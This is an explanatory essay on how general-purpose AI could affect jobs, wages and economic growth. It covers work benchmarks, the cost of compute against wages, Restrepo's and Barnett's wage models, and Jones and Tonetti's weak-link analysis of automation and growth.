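AI has improved at many kinds of text-based work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers make more than 60,000 evaluations of AI's answers to over 6,000 tasks from many occupations. Abilities mostly rose gradually and across the board, as one would expect if the same model does all the tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few narrow areas. This is good evidence for Russell's view that one system can learn many kinds of work, at least when the work is reading and writing.

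Models score lower on tasks that more closely resemble an employee's week. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to find the context themselves, and Epoch judged their work as it would judge its staff's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the available marks. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models tested, including the newest from the developers of Fable and Astra, met the standard for an employee. Eleven tasks at one small organisation can't represent the economy, but the examiners had the rare advantage of knowing from their own jobs what good work looked like.

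Judgment seems to be a common weakness, so an AI that can write a week's worth of software may still be poor at deciding which software is worth writing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes METR's November update, which included some tasks with no checkable answer. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

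All of these tests leave out large parts of working life. Each task in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index has one set of instructions and one delivery, so neither test covers negotiating, calming an angry customer, training an apprentice or changing course halfway through. They also leave out care work and skilled manual trades. Neither measures how fast a system learns an unfamiliar occupation, which is part of Russell's definition. The ARC-AGI-3 games do measure learning speed, but only on very short tasks.

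## When machines replace workers, and what happens to wages

Suppose a future system passed all of those tests, including ones that last for months. In the World Economic Forum interview, Russell says that nobody would still have their job if everyone on Earth had a twin who was more cheerful, less hungover and "willing to work for nothing".

The worry is old. Russell mentions that Aristotle, in about 350 BC, thought nobody would need workers if looms could weave and plectrums could play the lyre by themselves. John Maynard Keynes called the problem "technological unemployment" in 1930. Economists long believed they had a mathematical proof that it could not happen, but Russell offers the twins as a counterexample.

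Economists usually reply that people spend the money that machines save, which creates other work. History supports this. The economist Noah Smith (2024) points out in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation, despite the automation in between. People also found new occupations, such as digital media marketing, which did not exist in 1950.

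Free twins could do that other work too. But zero is too strong an answer to Russell's question, because each person has only one twin. Once every twin was busy, a firm that wanted more work done would have to hire a human or outbid another firm for a twin, so the twins' suppliers could charge for them. Russell's answer would be right if twins were free and unlimited. AI is somewhere between these two cases. Copying the software costs almost nothing, but every copy needs chips and electricity, so people's jobs depend on what an hour of machine work costs.

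### What an hour of machine work costs

A firm that looks only at cost automates a task once the compute for it costs less than the wage. Suppose a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second rents for $2 an hour. A job that needs 10¹⁶ operations per second takes ten chips and costs $20 an hour, while one that needs 10¹⁸ takes a thousand chips and costs $2,000 an hour. If people charge $40 an hour for either job, the firm automates the first and keeps hiring people for the second until better chips or software cut its cost fiftyfold. Carlsmith's range for the whole brain is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, which would cost from two cents to $200 an hour at that rental price.

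Actual rents are a little higher. An Nvidia H100, a chip of roughly that speed, rented for $2.74 an hour in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), while the median advertised rate was $3.53. At $2.74, the two jobs would cost about $27 and $2,740 an hour. In the spring of 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in H100 rents as demand for AI services jumped. After such a rise, a firm that had barely found it worthwhile to automate a task might go back to hiring people.

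### What finished tasks cost

Nobody knows how many operations most jobs need, so researchers usually compare the prices of finished tasks. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), people charged an average of $24.79 per task, while AI agents cost $0.94 with one model and $2.39 with another. The price of work of a given quality has also fallen quickly. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), a test of 690 office tasks, finds that Qwen3.5 outperforms GPT-4, the best model of 2024, at about one-hundredth the cost.

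These prices leave out the time it takes someone to check the work. On GDPval, the test of office tasks described in the previous section, Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that an expert needs 109 minutes to review a model's answer, at a cost of $86. An expert working alone takes 404 minutes to do a task, while GPT-5 produces a draft in about 4.5. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates that if every draft is good enough after review, the work goes 3.56 times faster. But experts preferred GPT-5's draft to a professional's work only 39% of the time, and if someone has to redo the other 61% from scratch, the calculated speedup falls to 1.12 times.

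OpenAI had announced a speedup of about 100 times, which counts only the model's time. Newer models need fewer corrections, but even a perfect model that answered instantly could not make this process more than 3.7 times faster unless people reviewed its work more quickly or stopped reviewing some of it.

Mistakes can cost more than the work itself. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) adds them to the cost condition, so that an organisation saves by switching to a machine only when

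C(machine) + λ × R(machine) < C(person) + λ × R(person)

Here C is the cost of the work, R is its risk, and λ is the weight the organisation gives to risk. Suppose it costs $10 for the program to estimate the price of an extension and $100 for the building firm's owner to do it. If the program makes a $10,000 mistake in 2% of its estimates and the owner in 1%, the average cost per estimate, including mistakes, is $210 for the program and $200 for the owner. The owner should therefore keep doing the estimates, even though the program produces them for a tenth of the price.

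The philosopher Toby Ord asks whether the hourly cost of AI agents is rising as they take on longer tasks. A software engineer charges about eight times as much for an eight-hour task as for a one-hour task. If agents' hourly cost is rising, people could stay cheaper on the longest tasks for some time after agents learned to do them. The hourly cost could rise even though the price of any one task is falling rapidly, because each new model is also used for tasks that earlier models could not do at all.

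In July, METR (2026) proposed measuring an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become better value than the agent. It tested the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimates that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or very roughly $2,500. The Decoder reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far. Much of the human time went into ideas that failed, so an agent would need to be good at choosing what to try, as well as cheap.

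Some companies already spend more on AI than on staff. In Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026), a vice president at Nvidia said the company's deep learning team spent far more on computing than on employees. But a team that trains AI models needs a lot of computing whether people or AI do its work. A large bill may also come from heavy use of a cheap service, so it is weak evidence about the cost of any one task.

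### Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI

All these comparisons take the wage as given, but wages would change if machines could do everything. Restrepo models what they would be in the long run, starting from two premises:

1. AI can do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute.
2. The world's compute is finite at any moment but grows without limit.

Restrepo estimates that the world's computing capacity grew from 10¹⁵ operations per second in 1980 to 10¹⁸ in 2007 and about 10²¹ today.

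The model divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential for growth. Output can't keep rising unless people or machines do more and more of it, or its value increases without limit. Restrepo's examples include growing food, producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Supplementary work is pleasant or useful, but the economy can keep growing without more of it, and its price need not rise very far. Restrepo's suggested examples are arts and crafts, hospitality, design and perhaps academic economics.

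Under these premises, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. Suppose people went on laying all the bricks while computers did everything else. Each year there would be more compute to produce drawings and permits, but the number of walls built would not grow. The value of a wall would rise until using compute to lay bricks was worth it, however much compute that took. The value of supplementary work need not rise like this, so the economy may leave some of it to people permanently.

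Once AI can do every kind of bottleneck work, workers and computers become interchangeable. If all work is bottleneck work, total output is

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute it would take to replace all the workers, and A is the output from each unit of compute. In the usual model of an economy, people and machines make each other more productive. Here a worker just adds a fixed amount, as an extra set of chips would.

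Suppose ten chips could do the work of any one worker in a country, and each chip produces $2 of output an hour. No employer would pay a worker more than $20 an hour, because ten chips would do the same work for that price. Competition between employers would also keep the wage from falling below $20.

| Chips | Output per hour | Wage per hour | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $40 million | $20 | 50% |
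| 100 million | $220 million | $20 | 9% |
| 1 billion | $2.02 billion | $20 | 1% |

Labour's share of income falls towards zero, but the wage stays the same because chips do not become worthless as they become plentiful. When machines can do every task, doubling both chips and workers doubles output, so each chip remains as useful as before.

More efficient software would not necessarily hurt workers in general. If every task needed half as much compute, each chip would produce twice as much. A worker who had done the work of ten chips would now do the work of five, and would still earn $20. But if only bricklaying needed half as much compute, bricklayers' wages would fall and other people's would rise slightly.

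Restrepo also argues that total wages would be higher than before AGI. Suppose a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people had before. They would produce as much as they used to and earn their old average wage. If that were more than they could earn outside, a competitive economy would already have sent them there. So average wages outside the zone must be at least as high as the old ones. But some workers may still lose a great deal, and the zone needs land and materials, for which the AI economy could outbid it.

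### Comparative advantage

Many economists would expect people to keep some jobs even if AI were better at all of them. They rely on comparative advantage, a principle that David Ricardo developed to explain trade between countries. Smith gives the example of an investor who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because the investor's time is worth more spent on deals.

Smith supposes that an AI using a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor in an hour-long appointment, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer in the same time. A human doctor produces $200 in the same appointment. Society gets $1,000 if the AI sees the patient, but $2,200 if the human sees the patient and the AI does the engineering. The human doctor therefore keeps the job, despite producing only a fifth as much value in it as the AI would.

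The argument depends on compute being scarce, as Smith says. He writes that people can keep good jobs if something limits the amount of AI without limiting people in the same way. In Restrepo's model, compute is always somewhat scarce, but there is more of it every year. Engineers run out of projects worth $2,000, while the number of human doctors stays the same and appointments become relatively more valuable. Eventually a unit of compute is worth as much in medicine as in engineering, and AI does both. The doctor can still find work but earns only a fifth as much as a unit of compute.

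This is consistent with Ricardo. An AI economy would be a very large trading partner, and when a very large country trades with a small one, the large country may produce both goods, in which case its costs set their relative prices.

Smith argues that no amount of compute would make comparative advantage irrelevant, because a richer society would keep finding more valuable uses for AI and would therefore give up more by diverting it to appointments. In Restrepo's basic model, however, the value of a unit of compute levels off. An extended version that includes scientific research comes closer to Smith's view, because better technology makes both compute and workers more productive, so wages can keep rising. Even then, total output rises faster than wages, and the labour share still goes to zero.

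Comparative advantage alone does not determine how high wages will be. There is nearly always some job for a person who will accept a low enough wage.

### Getting there from today's economy

Thompson and colleagues point to a gap in Restrepo's reassurance about wages. Restrepo compares a world with AGI to one in which computers do no work, but today's economy is already partly automated. Wages today may be higher than they would be without computers, so they could fall and still be above Restrepo's baseline.

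How wages change during automation also depends on whether chips or software are limiting it. If software can already do the tasks but chips are too scarce, firms automate gradually as compute becomes cheaper, starting with the tasks that need the least compute. Workers have time to move to other tasks, and total wages rise throughout, although workers in a particular trade may have bad years.

If software is the obstacle to automation, change comes in jumps. An electrician, for example, might write quotations, fill in safety certificates and wire houses. When AI takes over the paperwork, the electrician can spend more time wiring and may earn more, because wiring now limits the work. When a robot learns to wire houses as well, the electrician has no other electrical task to move to, and the wage drops at once to the cost of the robot's compute.

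Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, sees signs of this pattern in the building trades. Workers on data-centre projects earn about $81,800 a year on average, roughly 32% more than workers on other projects, and some electricians make $260,000. But any construction boom raises builders' pay. Showing that Restrepo's mechanism was responsible would require evidence that electricians' work became more valuable because machines took over other tasks.

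Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute will keep growing as the second premise requires. Ordinary processors became 52% faster each year from 1994 to 2003, but only 4% faster each year from 2015 to 2018. Progress in specialised AI chips has slowed less, but they will eventually reach the same physical limits. If the world's compute stopped growing, the labour share would stop falling before it reached zero.

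Better software can substitute for more chips. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that improvements to the algorithms behind language models between 2014 and 2023 were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute, compared with a 45-fold gain from more efficient hardware. Such progress can quickly change a forecast. In 2025 they gave the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as an example of a stubborn problem, noting that the best AI scored only 16%, but the top competition score has since risen to over 91%.

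### If physical work stays expensive

Restrepo's model allows some tasks to take far more compute than others, and physical work is the obvious candidate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* examines what happens if some of it remains beyond machines altogether. Output in this version is

Y = A × C^(1−β) × P^β

where C is mental work, P is physical work and β is the share of income that goes to physical work. If computers do all the mental work but some essential physical task is impossible for them, the labour share settles at β. With β at one half, workers would keep half of national income for good, and their wages would rise as AI made the economy richer.

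That result holds only if machines can never do some task, or if total compute is limited. If the physical task just takes a huge amount of compute, and compute keeps growing, the labour share eventually goes to zero. In a worked example from the same paper, physical work takes ten million times as much compute as mental work, and compute grows by about 22% a year. Machines take over mental work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92 years.

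These dates mean very little. The example treats the world's computing capacity per second as its capacity per year, and correcting that alone would cut the 92 years to about six. But the example also includes only about 500,000 full-time workers, and a realistic workforce would push the date back by decades. The paper still shows convincingly that a very large difference in cost only delays the fall of the labour share, while a task that machines can never do prevents it.

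Machines that lay bricks or wire houses seem physically possible, since human bodies are physical systems too. The better argument for workers keeping a share of income is that scarce materials or energy might limit the number of robots. But the income might then go to the owners of the scarce resource rather than to bricklayers.

### Could wages fall below the cost of living?

Restrepo's argument that average wages rise assumes that nothing except compute and human skill is scarce. Matthew Barnett explores the alternative in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, using the formula

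Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

where L is labour, including AI workers, K is machines and buildings, W is land, and A is the level of technology. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1. A wage is what one more worker adds to output, so it falls when labour grows faster than the things people work with.

The table shows what this formula implies if a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1, with land and technology fixed.

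| Labour, human and AI | Machines and buildings | Change in wages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | No change | −60% |
| 10 times as much | 10 times as much | −21% |
| 1,000 times as much | No change | −94% |
| 1,000 times as much | 1,000 times as much | −50% |

Wages fall fastest if AI workers multiply while factories, roads and power lines do not. That could happen, since the world's compute doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge task. If machines and buildings keep up with the number of AI workers, land matters much less at first. In the last row, technology would only have to become twice as productive to cancel the fall in wages.

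Barnett therefore thinks that wages could rise for many years after AGI. The pessimistic forecast is about the very long run, when inventors run out of improvements. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Productivity growth must therefore stop at some point, but more AI workers could still compete for the same land and energy.

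In earlier societies, wages had a floor because the population shrank when pay was too low to live on. AI workers would remove that floor. They don't need food, and if they produced more than people from the same amount of energy, a person's work might be worth less than the food that person needs. Barnett guesses there is about a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

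Those odds look high given Barnett's own formula. Suppose wages started at 30 times subsistence and land kept its 10% share of income. Without any change in technology, labour and machines would both have to grow by a factor of about 600 trillion to push wages down to subsistence. The danger is much greater if land is hard to replace, so that its share of income rises as it becomes scarce, or if buildings and power stations lag far behind AI for decades.

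The usual warning is that horses lost their jobs despite having a comparative advantage in pulling things. Smith explains that horses needed stables on expensive urban land and people to look after them, and after motor vehicles arrived, other uses of that land and labour were more profitable. People and AI similarly compete for energy, and Smith concedes that AI's owners could bid up energy prices until ordinary people could not afford fuel or food.

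Smith nevertheless doubts that energy will be the main limit on AI. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, while energy prices have changed little, so something else must be making compute expensive. Governments could also limit how much land and energy data centres use, as Smith recommends, and people, unlike horses, can vote for such limits.

Workers could earn low wages without being poor. Restrepo notes that even if land became scarce, the total income from wages, land and other resources besides compute would still rise. A bricklayer who owned a field might live well on the rent, but one who owned nothing would depend on charity or the government.

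### Work that customers want from people

Russell exempts "the interpersonal professions" from the zero wage in the twin argument. In these jobs, it helps to know from experience what it is like, for example, to lose a parent. He thinks more and more people will move into them.

Restrepo thinks that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch, in medicine as well as in therapy. He asks whether parents would refuse better medical care for a sick child because it came from a machine. Very few would, because they want the child to get well. But someone grieving for a parent may want to talk to a person who has also lost one, and more compute cannot give a machine that experience.

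If some customers insist on a human, such as a human concert pianist, Restrepo's first premise is false for that work. His conclusion about growth can still hold because, as Thompson and colleagues point out, output can keep rising if machines do enough tasks, even if they don't do all of them.

The conclusion about labour's share of income is less secure. Suppose a country with an income of $1 trillion spends a tenth of it, $100 billion, on services that only people can provide. AI then raises its income to $10 trillion. If people keep spending a tenth on these services, the workers who provide them earn $1 trillion and the labour share can't fall below 10%. If people still want only $100 billion of these services, the share can fall to 1%.

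Thompson and colleagues note that as people get richer, they spend more of their income on healthcare, education and entertainment. This supports Russell's case, but much of that spending is on results, such as a cure or a qualification, which a machine could also deliver. Smith imagines a very rich society paying $300 for a haircut without hesitation, which might happen if customers wanted a human barber and there were not too many barbers.

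The other difficulty is that too many workers may compete for the jobs left to people. Restrepo expects people to keep doing most of the work in hospitality and live performance, partly because replicating it would take a lot of compute and growth does not depend on it. But in his model, firms leave such work to people because so many are already willing to do it that wages are too low to justify using compute. If millions of former office managers and electricians retrained as counsellors, they might find clients who wanted a human but still earn very little.

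## Why the tasks left to people limit the gain

The jobs that stay with people could limit how rich everyone else gets. Suppose a building firm finishes ten extensions a year, and a new program gives it unlimited free designs. The firm has only one electrician, who can wire ten extensions a year, so it still finishes ten. Its only gain is the money it used to spend on design.

Wiring is a weak link in this example, an essential task that limits total output however well the firm does everything else. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of economic development on this idea in 1993. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) says the theory was partly inspired by the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals brittle. It made no difference how well the other parts worked.

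The Stanford economist Charles Jones thinks weak links explain why computers have not made people vastly richer. A desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a computer can invert a matrix (a table of numbers) very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and neither electricity nor the internet changed that rate for long.

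### How easily one task makes up for another

Better designs can replace a little of the wiring. Putting the kitchen and bathroom next to the fuse box shortens the cables, so the electrician might wire 11 extensions a year instead of 10. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. When one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, a firm uses about σ% more of it for each unit of the other. At σ = 0, the firm needs the two in fixed proportions. At σ = 1 or above, unlimited designs would produce unlimited extensions, however little wiring the electrician did.

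Jones and Tonetti (2026) set σ at 0.3 for the American economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* If the price of design halved, a firm with that σ would use only about 23% more design per unit of wiring, so its spending on design would fall by 38% relative to its spending on wiring.

Similarly, although computers are now everywhere, their share of American business income has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, because their price fell faster than their use grew. If the tasks computers don't do were easy to replace, that share should have risen. The figures date from 2024, before most of the spending on AI data centres, so the trend may have changed since.

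Jones and Tonetti also cite estimates of 0.3 to 0.7 for how easily machines in general replace workers. They treat these as an upper limit on σ because the estimates include two effects. When machines get cheaper, firms use more of them in tasks that machines already do, and also give them new tasks. Only the first effect is part of σ.

### What infinite productivity would add

Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen to GDP if AI did some group of tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed. Their starting point can be written as

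1/Yʳ = a/Xʳ + b/Zʳ, with r = (1 − σ)/σ

where Y is total output, X is the amount of work done on the tasks AI takes over, and Z is the amount done on all other tasks. The numbers a and b stand for how important each group is. When σ is below 1, r is positive, so a small X or a small Z is enough to make Y small.

In a competitive economy, each term's share of the right-hand side is also that group's share of GDP. If the tasks AI takes over are worth a share s, then b/Zʳ makes up the remaining 1 − s. Now let X grow without limit. The term a/Xʳ shrinks to nothing and only b/Zʳ is left, so 1/Yʳ falls to 1 − s times its old value. Output is therefore multiplied by

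(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Tasks that AI does infinitely well | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Cognitive work, a third of GDP | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% of all tasks, by value | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Unlimited free software would raise American GDP by about 1% at σ = 0.3. Jones and Tonetti assume that workers receive two thirds of GDP and that half of this pays for cognitive work, meaning work someone could do remotely at a computer. Doing all of that work infinitely well would raise GDP by 19%. If cognitive work earns only a third of wages, which seemed a reasonable guess from the surveys of occupations, the gain is 11%.

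At σ = 0.5 the formula becomes 1/(1 − s), which is the ceiling in Amdahl's law. The economy then behaves like the extension, which took 20 weeks to build no matter how quickly the computer did the planning. A lower σ reduces the ceiling further, because extra help with one task is worth even less when the others don't keep up.

The gain depends heavily on σ when AI does nearly everything. Automating 95% of tasks yields a gain of less than fourfold if σ is 0.3, but 8,000-fold if σ is 0.75. Nobody has observed an economy that automated, so the estimates of σ come from much smaller changes. They are more reliable for software than for the bottom row of the table.

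### How much past growth came from automation

To forecast what AI will do, Jones and Tonetti first estimated what earlier machines did. Official statistics don't record which tasks machines have taken over, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and writes reports. For each industry, it listed 100 or more essential tasks that existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do, such as fitting a car's windscreen. It then estimated how much of each task machines did in each decade.

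By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people were still doing.

Automating a task adds almost nothing to productivity at first. A building firm switches to an estimating program when the program becomes slightly cheaper than the owner's time, so the initial saving is small. The gain comes later, as programs improve every year while the owner would still take an afternoon over an estimate. Since 1950, according to Jones and Tonetti, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs.

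Better machines would have raised productivity far less without new tasks to use them on. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if firms had stopped giving machines new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at their actual rate, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity would have been lost. Total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined, and it grew by 1.2% a year. Machines would have become very good at the third of tasks they already did, but the other two thirds would have held the economy back.

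These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If machines had taken over new tasks at half the estimated rate, their lead over people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and most of the explanation for past growth would disappear. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT measure the key "weak link" in their results.

The numbers have changed from draft to draft. In January, machines' lead was at least five points a year in every industry studied, and freezing automation in 1950 would have eliminated essentially all productivity growth. By March, the lead was at least three points and the loss was 87%. Jones and Tonetti used a σ of 0.5 in slides from early January and 0.3 in March, and a later draft uses 0.2. With these values, the gain from doing all cognitive work infinitely well is 50%, 19% and 11% respectively. The explanation has stayed the same,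 but none of the percentages is reliable on its own.

### Two simulated futures

The study ends with a simulation in which automation leads to more automation. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and some of those tasks are in research, which then produces more ideas. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get only 0.5% better at their own tasks each year.

The simulation has two versions. In one, machines keep improving at the pace of private business as a whole. In the other, machines in every industry improve as fast as those in the computer industry, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Jones calls the second version "Moore's Law everywhere", after the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The table gives the figures from Jones's slides of May 2026, which are newer than the March draft.

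| Pace at which machines improve | Year | Growth per year | Income per person, compared with steady 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 2040 | 2.3% | 1.04 times |
| Private business | 2060 | 2.6% | 1.15 times |
| Private business | 2080 | 3.0% | 1.38 times |
| Computer industry | 2030 | 7.3% | 1.5 times |
| Computer industry | 2040 | 13.0% | 3.2 times |

At the first pace, 40 years of accelerating automation leave people only 15% richer than they would otherwise have been. At the second, income per person is more than 20 times the old trend by 2050. In the March draft, it becomes infinite before 2060 unless only people can ever do some essential tasks. Infinite income is impossible, so by then something the model leaves out, such as land or energy, would have to slow growth.

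The faster version starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.7% a year, which did not happen, so its dates make more sense as delays from when the speedup begins. In this version, growth would reach 13% about 20 years after machines everywhere began to improve as fast as computers.

Whether growth keeps accelerating depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ. For the case where people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, they approximate it as

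Φ = (p + x/(1 − σ)) / g

where p is how fast people improve at their tasks, x is the share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the economy's growth rate at the start, which is 3% with population growth included. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. With p at 0.5% and σ at 0.3, Φ is about 1 for private business, where x is 1.7%, and about 2 for the computer industry, where x is 4%.

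The more exact calculation for private business gives 0.95, just below the threshold. Growth then climbs extremely slowly towards 19% a year and stays there. With σ at 0.5, the same approximation gives 1.3, so growth would explode. A modest change in σ, which economists can't measure precisely, therefore leads to a very different long-run forecast.

The results for the next few decades are less sensitive to it. Output in 2060 was 19% above trend in the January draft, 13% in the March draft and 15% in the May draft. Jones uses self-driving cars to show how slowly the last few weak links can be automated. They completed a long desert race in 2005, and more than 20 years later people still do most of the driving. Even so, Jones expects AI to change the world between 2015 and 2045 much more than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

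### What the formula leaves out

The formula for infinite productivity assumes that people who lose their tasks to AI don't take up others. But some would retrain, such as office managers who become electricians. Suppose cognitive and physical workers each earn a third of GDP, and all the cognitive workers become as good at physical work as the people already doing it. The physical workforce then doubles, and at σ = 0.3 GDP rises by 48% instead of 19%.

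Retraining matters even more when AI does nearly everything. If people did every task at first and then all moved into the last 5%, each of those tasks would have 20 times as many workers. Output would rise 72-fold, compared with 3.6-fold if nobody moved. The 72-fold rise is an upper limit, since a 55-year-old accountant may never become a good electrician. Jones and Tonetti's simulations already include people moving to the remaining tasks, so retraining is an objection to the simple formula but not to the slow growth in the table above.

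Firms can also redesign their work so that they need less of the scarce task. The building firm might order wall panels from a factory where robots have already fitted the cables, leaving the electrician only the final connections. Jones and Tonetti treat such changes as new procedures for old tasks, as when farmers went from tilling the soil by hand to using an ox and plough, and later a tractor guided by satellite. In their model, a new procedure has the same effect as a better machine, so the historical figures already include past redesigns. Those figures remain a good guide as long as firms redesign their work at roughly the old pace, but AI could speed up redesign too.

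The economy may also be more flexible than any one firm. *Comment on Barnett 2025* describes a model with two layers, in which accounting and bricklaying businesses each combine two kinds of input and another firm combines what they produce. A builder can't replace bricks with bookkeeping, but if home extensions become relatively expensive, customers can put them off and buy more of what machines make cheaply. This switching raises σ for the whole economy, and firms and customers probably do more of it when they have years to adjust.

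Jones and Tonetti's best reply is that the share of income going to computers fell, even though firms and customers had more than 20 years to find new uses for ever cheaper computing. This is good evidence that σ was below 1 for the computers of that period. But it doesn't rule out a σ of 0.5, which would be enough to raise the gain from cognitive work to 50%.

### Does history still apply?

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, is the most direct challenge. It accepts the model but rejects the assumption that people will remain the weak links for decades. Once machines can do the remaining tasks, those tasks will no longer limit growth, however much the economy needs them. Something else will, probably energy.

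On this view, the past is a poor guide because each earlier machine had to be built for one job. About a decade ago, developers began making systems whose learning carries over from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of the effect. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical person at general work around the end of this decade. He also expects growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040, more than twice the rate in Jones's fastest version.

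The argument is logically sound. In the model, growth is slow because people still have to do some essential tasks, so a machine that learned all of them would end the slow growth. The date is much harder to believe. So far, robots have done well mainly at single tasks their developers chose. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that will probably stay with people for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. A robot would have to do that work safely in unfamiliar places, and rapid improvement on software tasks is little evidence that it could.

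Bayesian Investor thinks different views about robots explain nearly all of the disagreement with Jones. But *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) finds that experts more generally disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI will progress. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) likewise traces the split between economists and AI researchers largely to how seriously each side takes weak links. However, two people who both assume "highly capable AI" may have different ideas of which tasks it would leave to people, in which case they also disagree about what AI can do.

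### When checking becomes the scarce task

If machines do more of the work, people's main remaining task may be checking it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that checking will become the new bottleneck. The cost of producing work with AI keeps falling, but checking it takes human time, which doesn't get cheaper in the same way.

Suppose a program gives the building firm's owner 1,000 designs in an afternoon, and each takes an hour to check properly. Working full time, the owner can check about 2,000 a year. Any more designs are useless unless the firm builds from them unchecked. In OpenAI's test of office tasks, the time experts needed for review also limited the speedup, to 3.7 times even for a perfect model.

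Firms will want to use machines to check the work too. This works well for mathematical proofs but less well for work that has no exact test. For example, an automated judge was far too lenient when it graded the freelance projects.

A system that met Russell's definition could presumably check a design as well as any person, since checking is a task that people do well. The bottleneck therefore seems most serious for systems that are nearly general. A fully general system wouldn't need a human checker's skill, but the law might still require a human check, and the owner might want a second opinion from someone who doesn't miss the same errors as the machine.

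Skipping the checks can be dangerous. Jones warns that weak links slow down the benefits of AI but may speed up the harm, because damaging one link is enough to break a chain. An AI that is superhuman at programming might add little to GDP while people still do everything else, but someone could use it to hack into the financial system.

### Why 95% is so far from 100%

Russell's definition covers *any* task that people can do well, and in these models the gain depends heavily on whether automation covers all tasks or only most of them. At σ = 0.3, if nobody moves to other work, automating 95% of tasks by value multiplies output by 3.6, automating 99% by about 7, and automating 99.9% by about 19. At 100%, human work no longer limits output.

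The tasks left to people affect both growth and who receives the income. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if even 3% of tasks stay with people for good, growth eventually slows to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve at those tasks. Nearly all income then goes to workers, because machines have made everything else plentiful and cheap. If machines can do every task, nearly all income goes to the owners of machines, as in Restrepo's model, and growth accelerates until something other than labour runs short.

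Jones sees the same difference within single jobs. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of the job, and when machines help with it, the radiologist's other tasks become more valuable. Driving for Uber involves fewer other tasks, so a self-driving car could take over the whole job and push drivers' pay down.

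In the March simulation, if automation proceeds at the pace of private business, an economy heading for 97% automation is indistinguishable for about 75 years from one heading for 100%. Strong growth and good wages during that time would therefore not prove that people will always have essential work.

The kind of task left to people matters as much as the number. An economy could keep building houses and discovering medicines even if no machine ever played football. Jones and Tonetti, however, treat every task as essential, including professional sport, which they list among those likely to stay with people. Restrepo's distinction between bottleneck and supplementary work is more useful here. It makes Russell's "any" stricter than the argument needs, because a system could fail at many things people enjoy doing and still remove the limit on growth, provided it could do all the essential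 work cheaply enough. Much of that work is physical, so a robot that could rewire old houses might be better evidence of future growth than another record score on office tasks.

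## What happens to growth if every task is automated

If machines could do every essential task, people's income could jump to a higher level and then keep growing at its old pace, or it could start growing faster. After a century, a country whose income doubled once would be twice as rich as it would otherwise have been, while a country whose growth rose from 2% to 4% a year would be seven times as rich.

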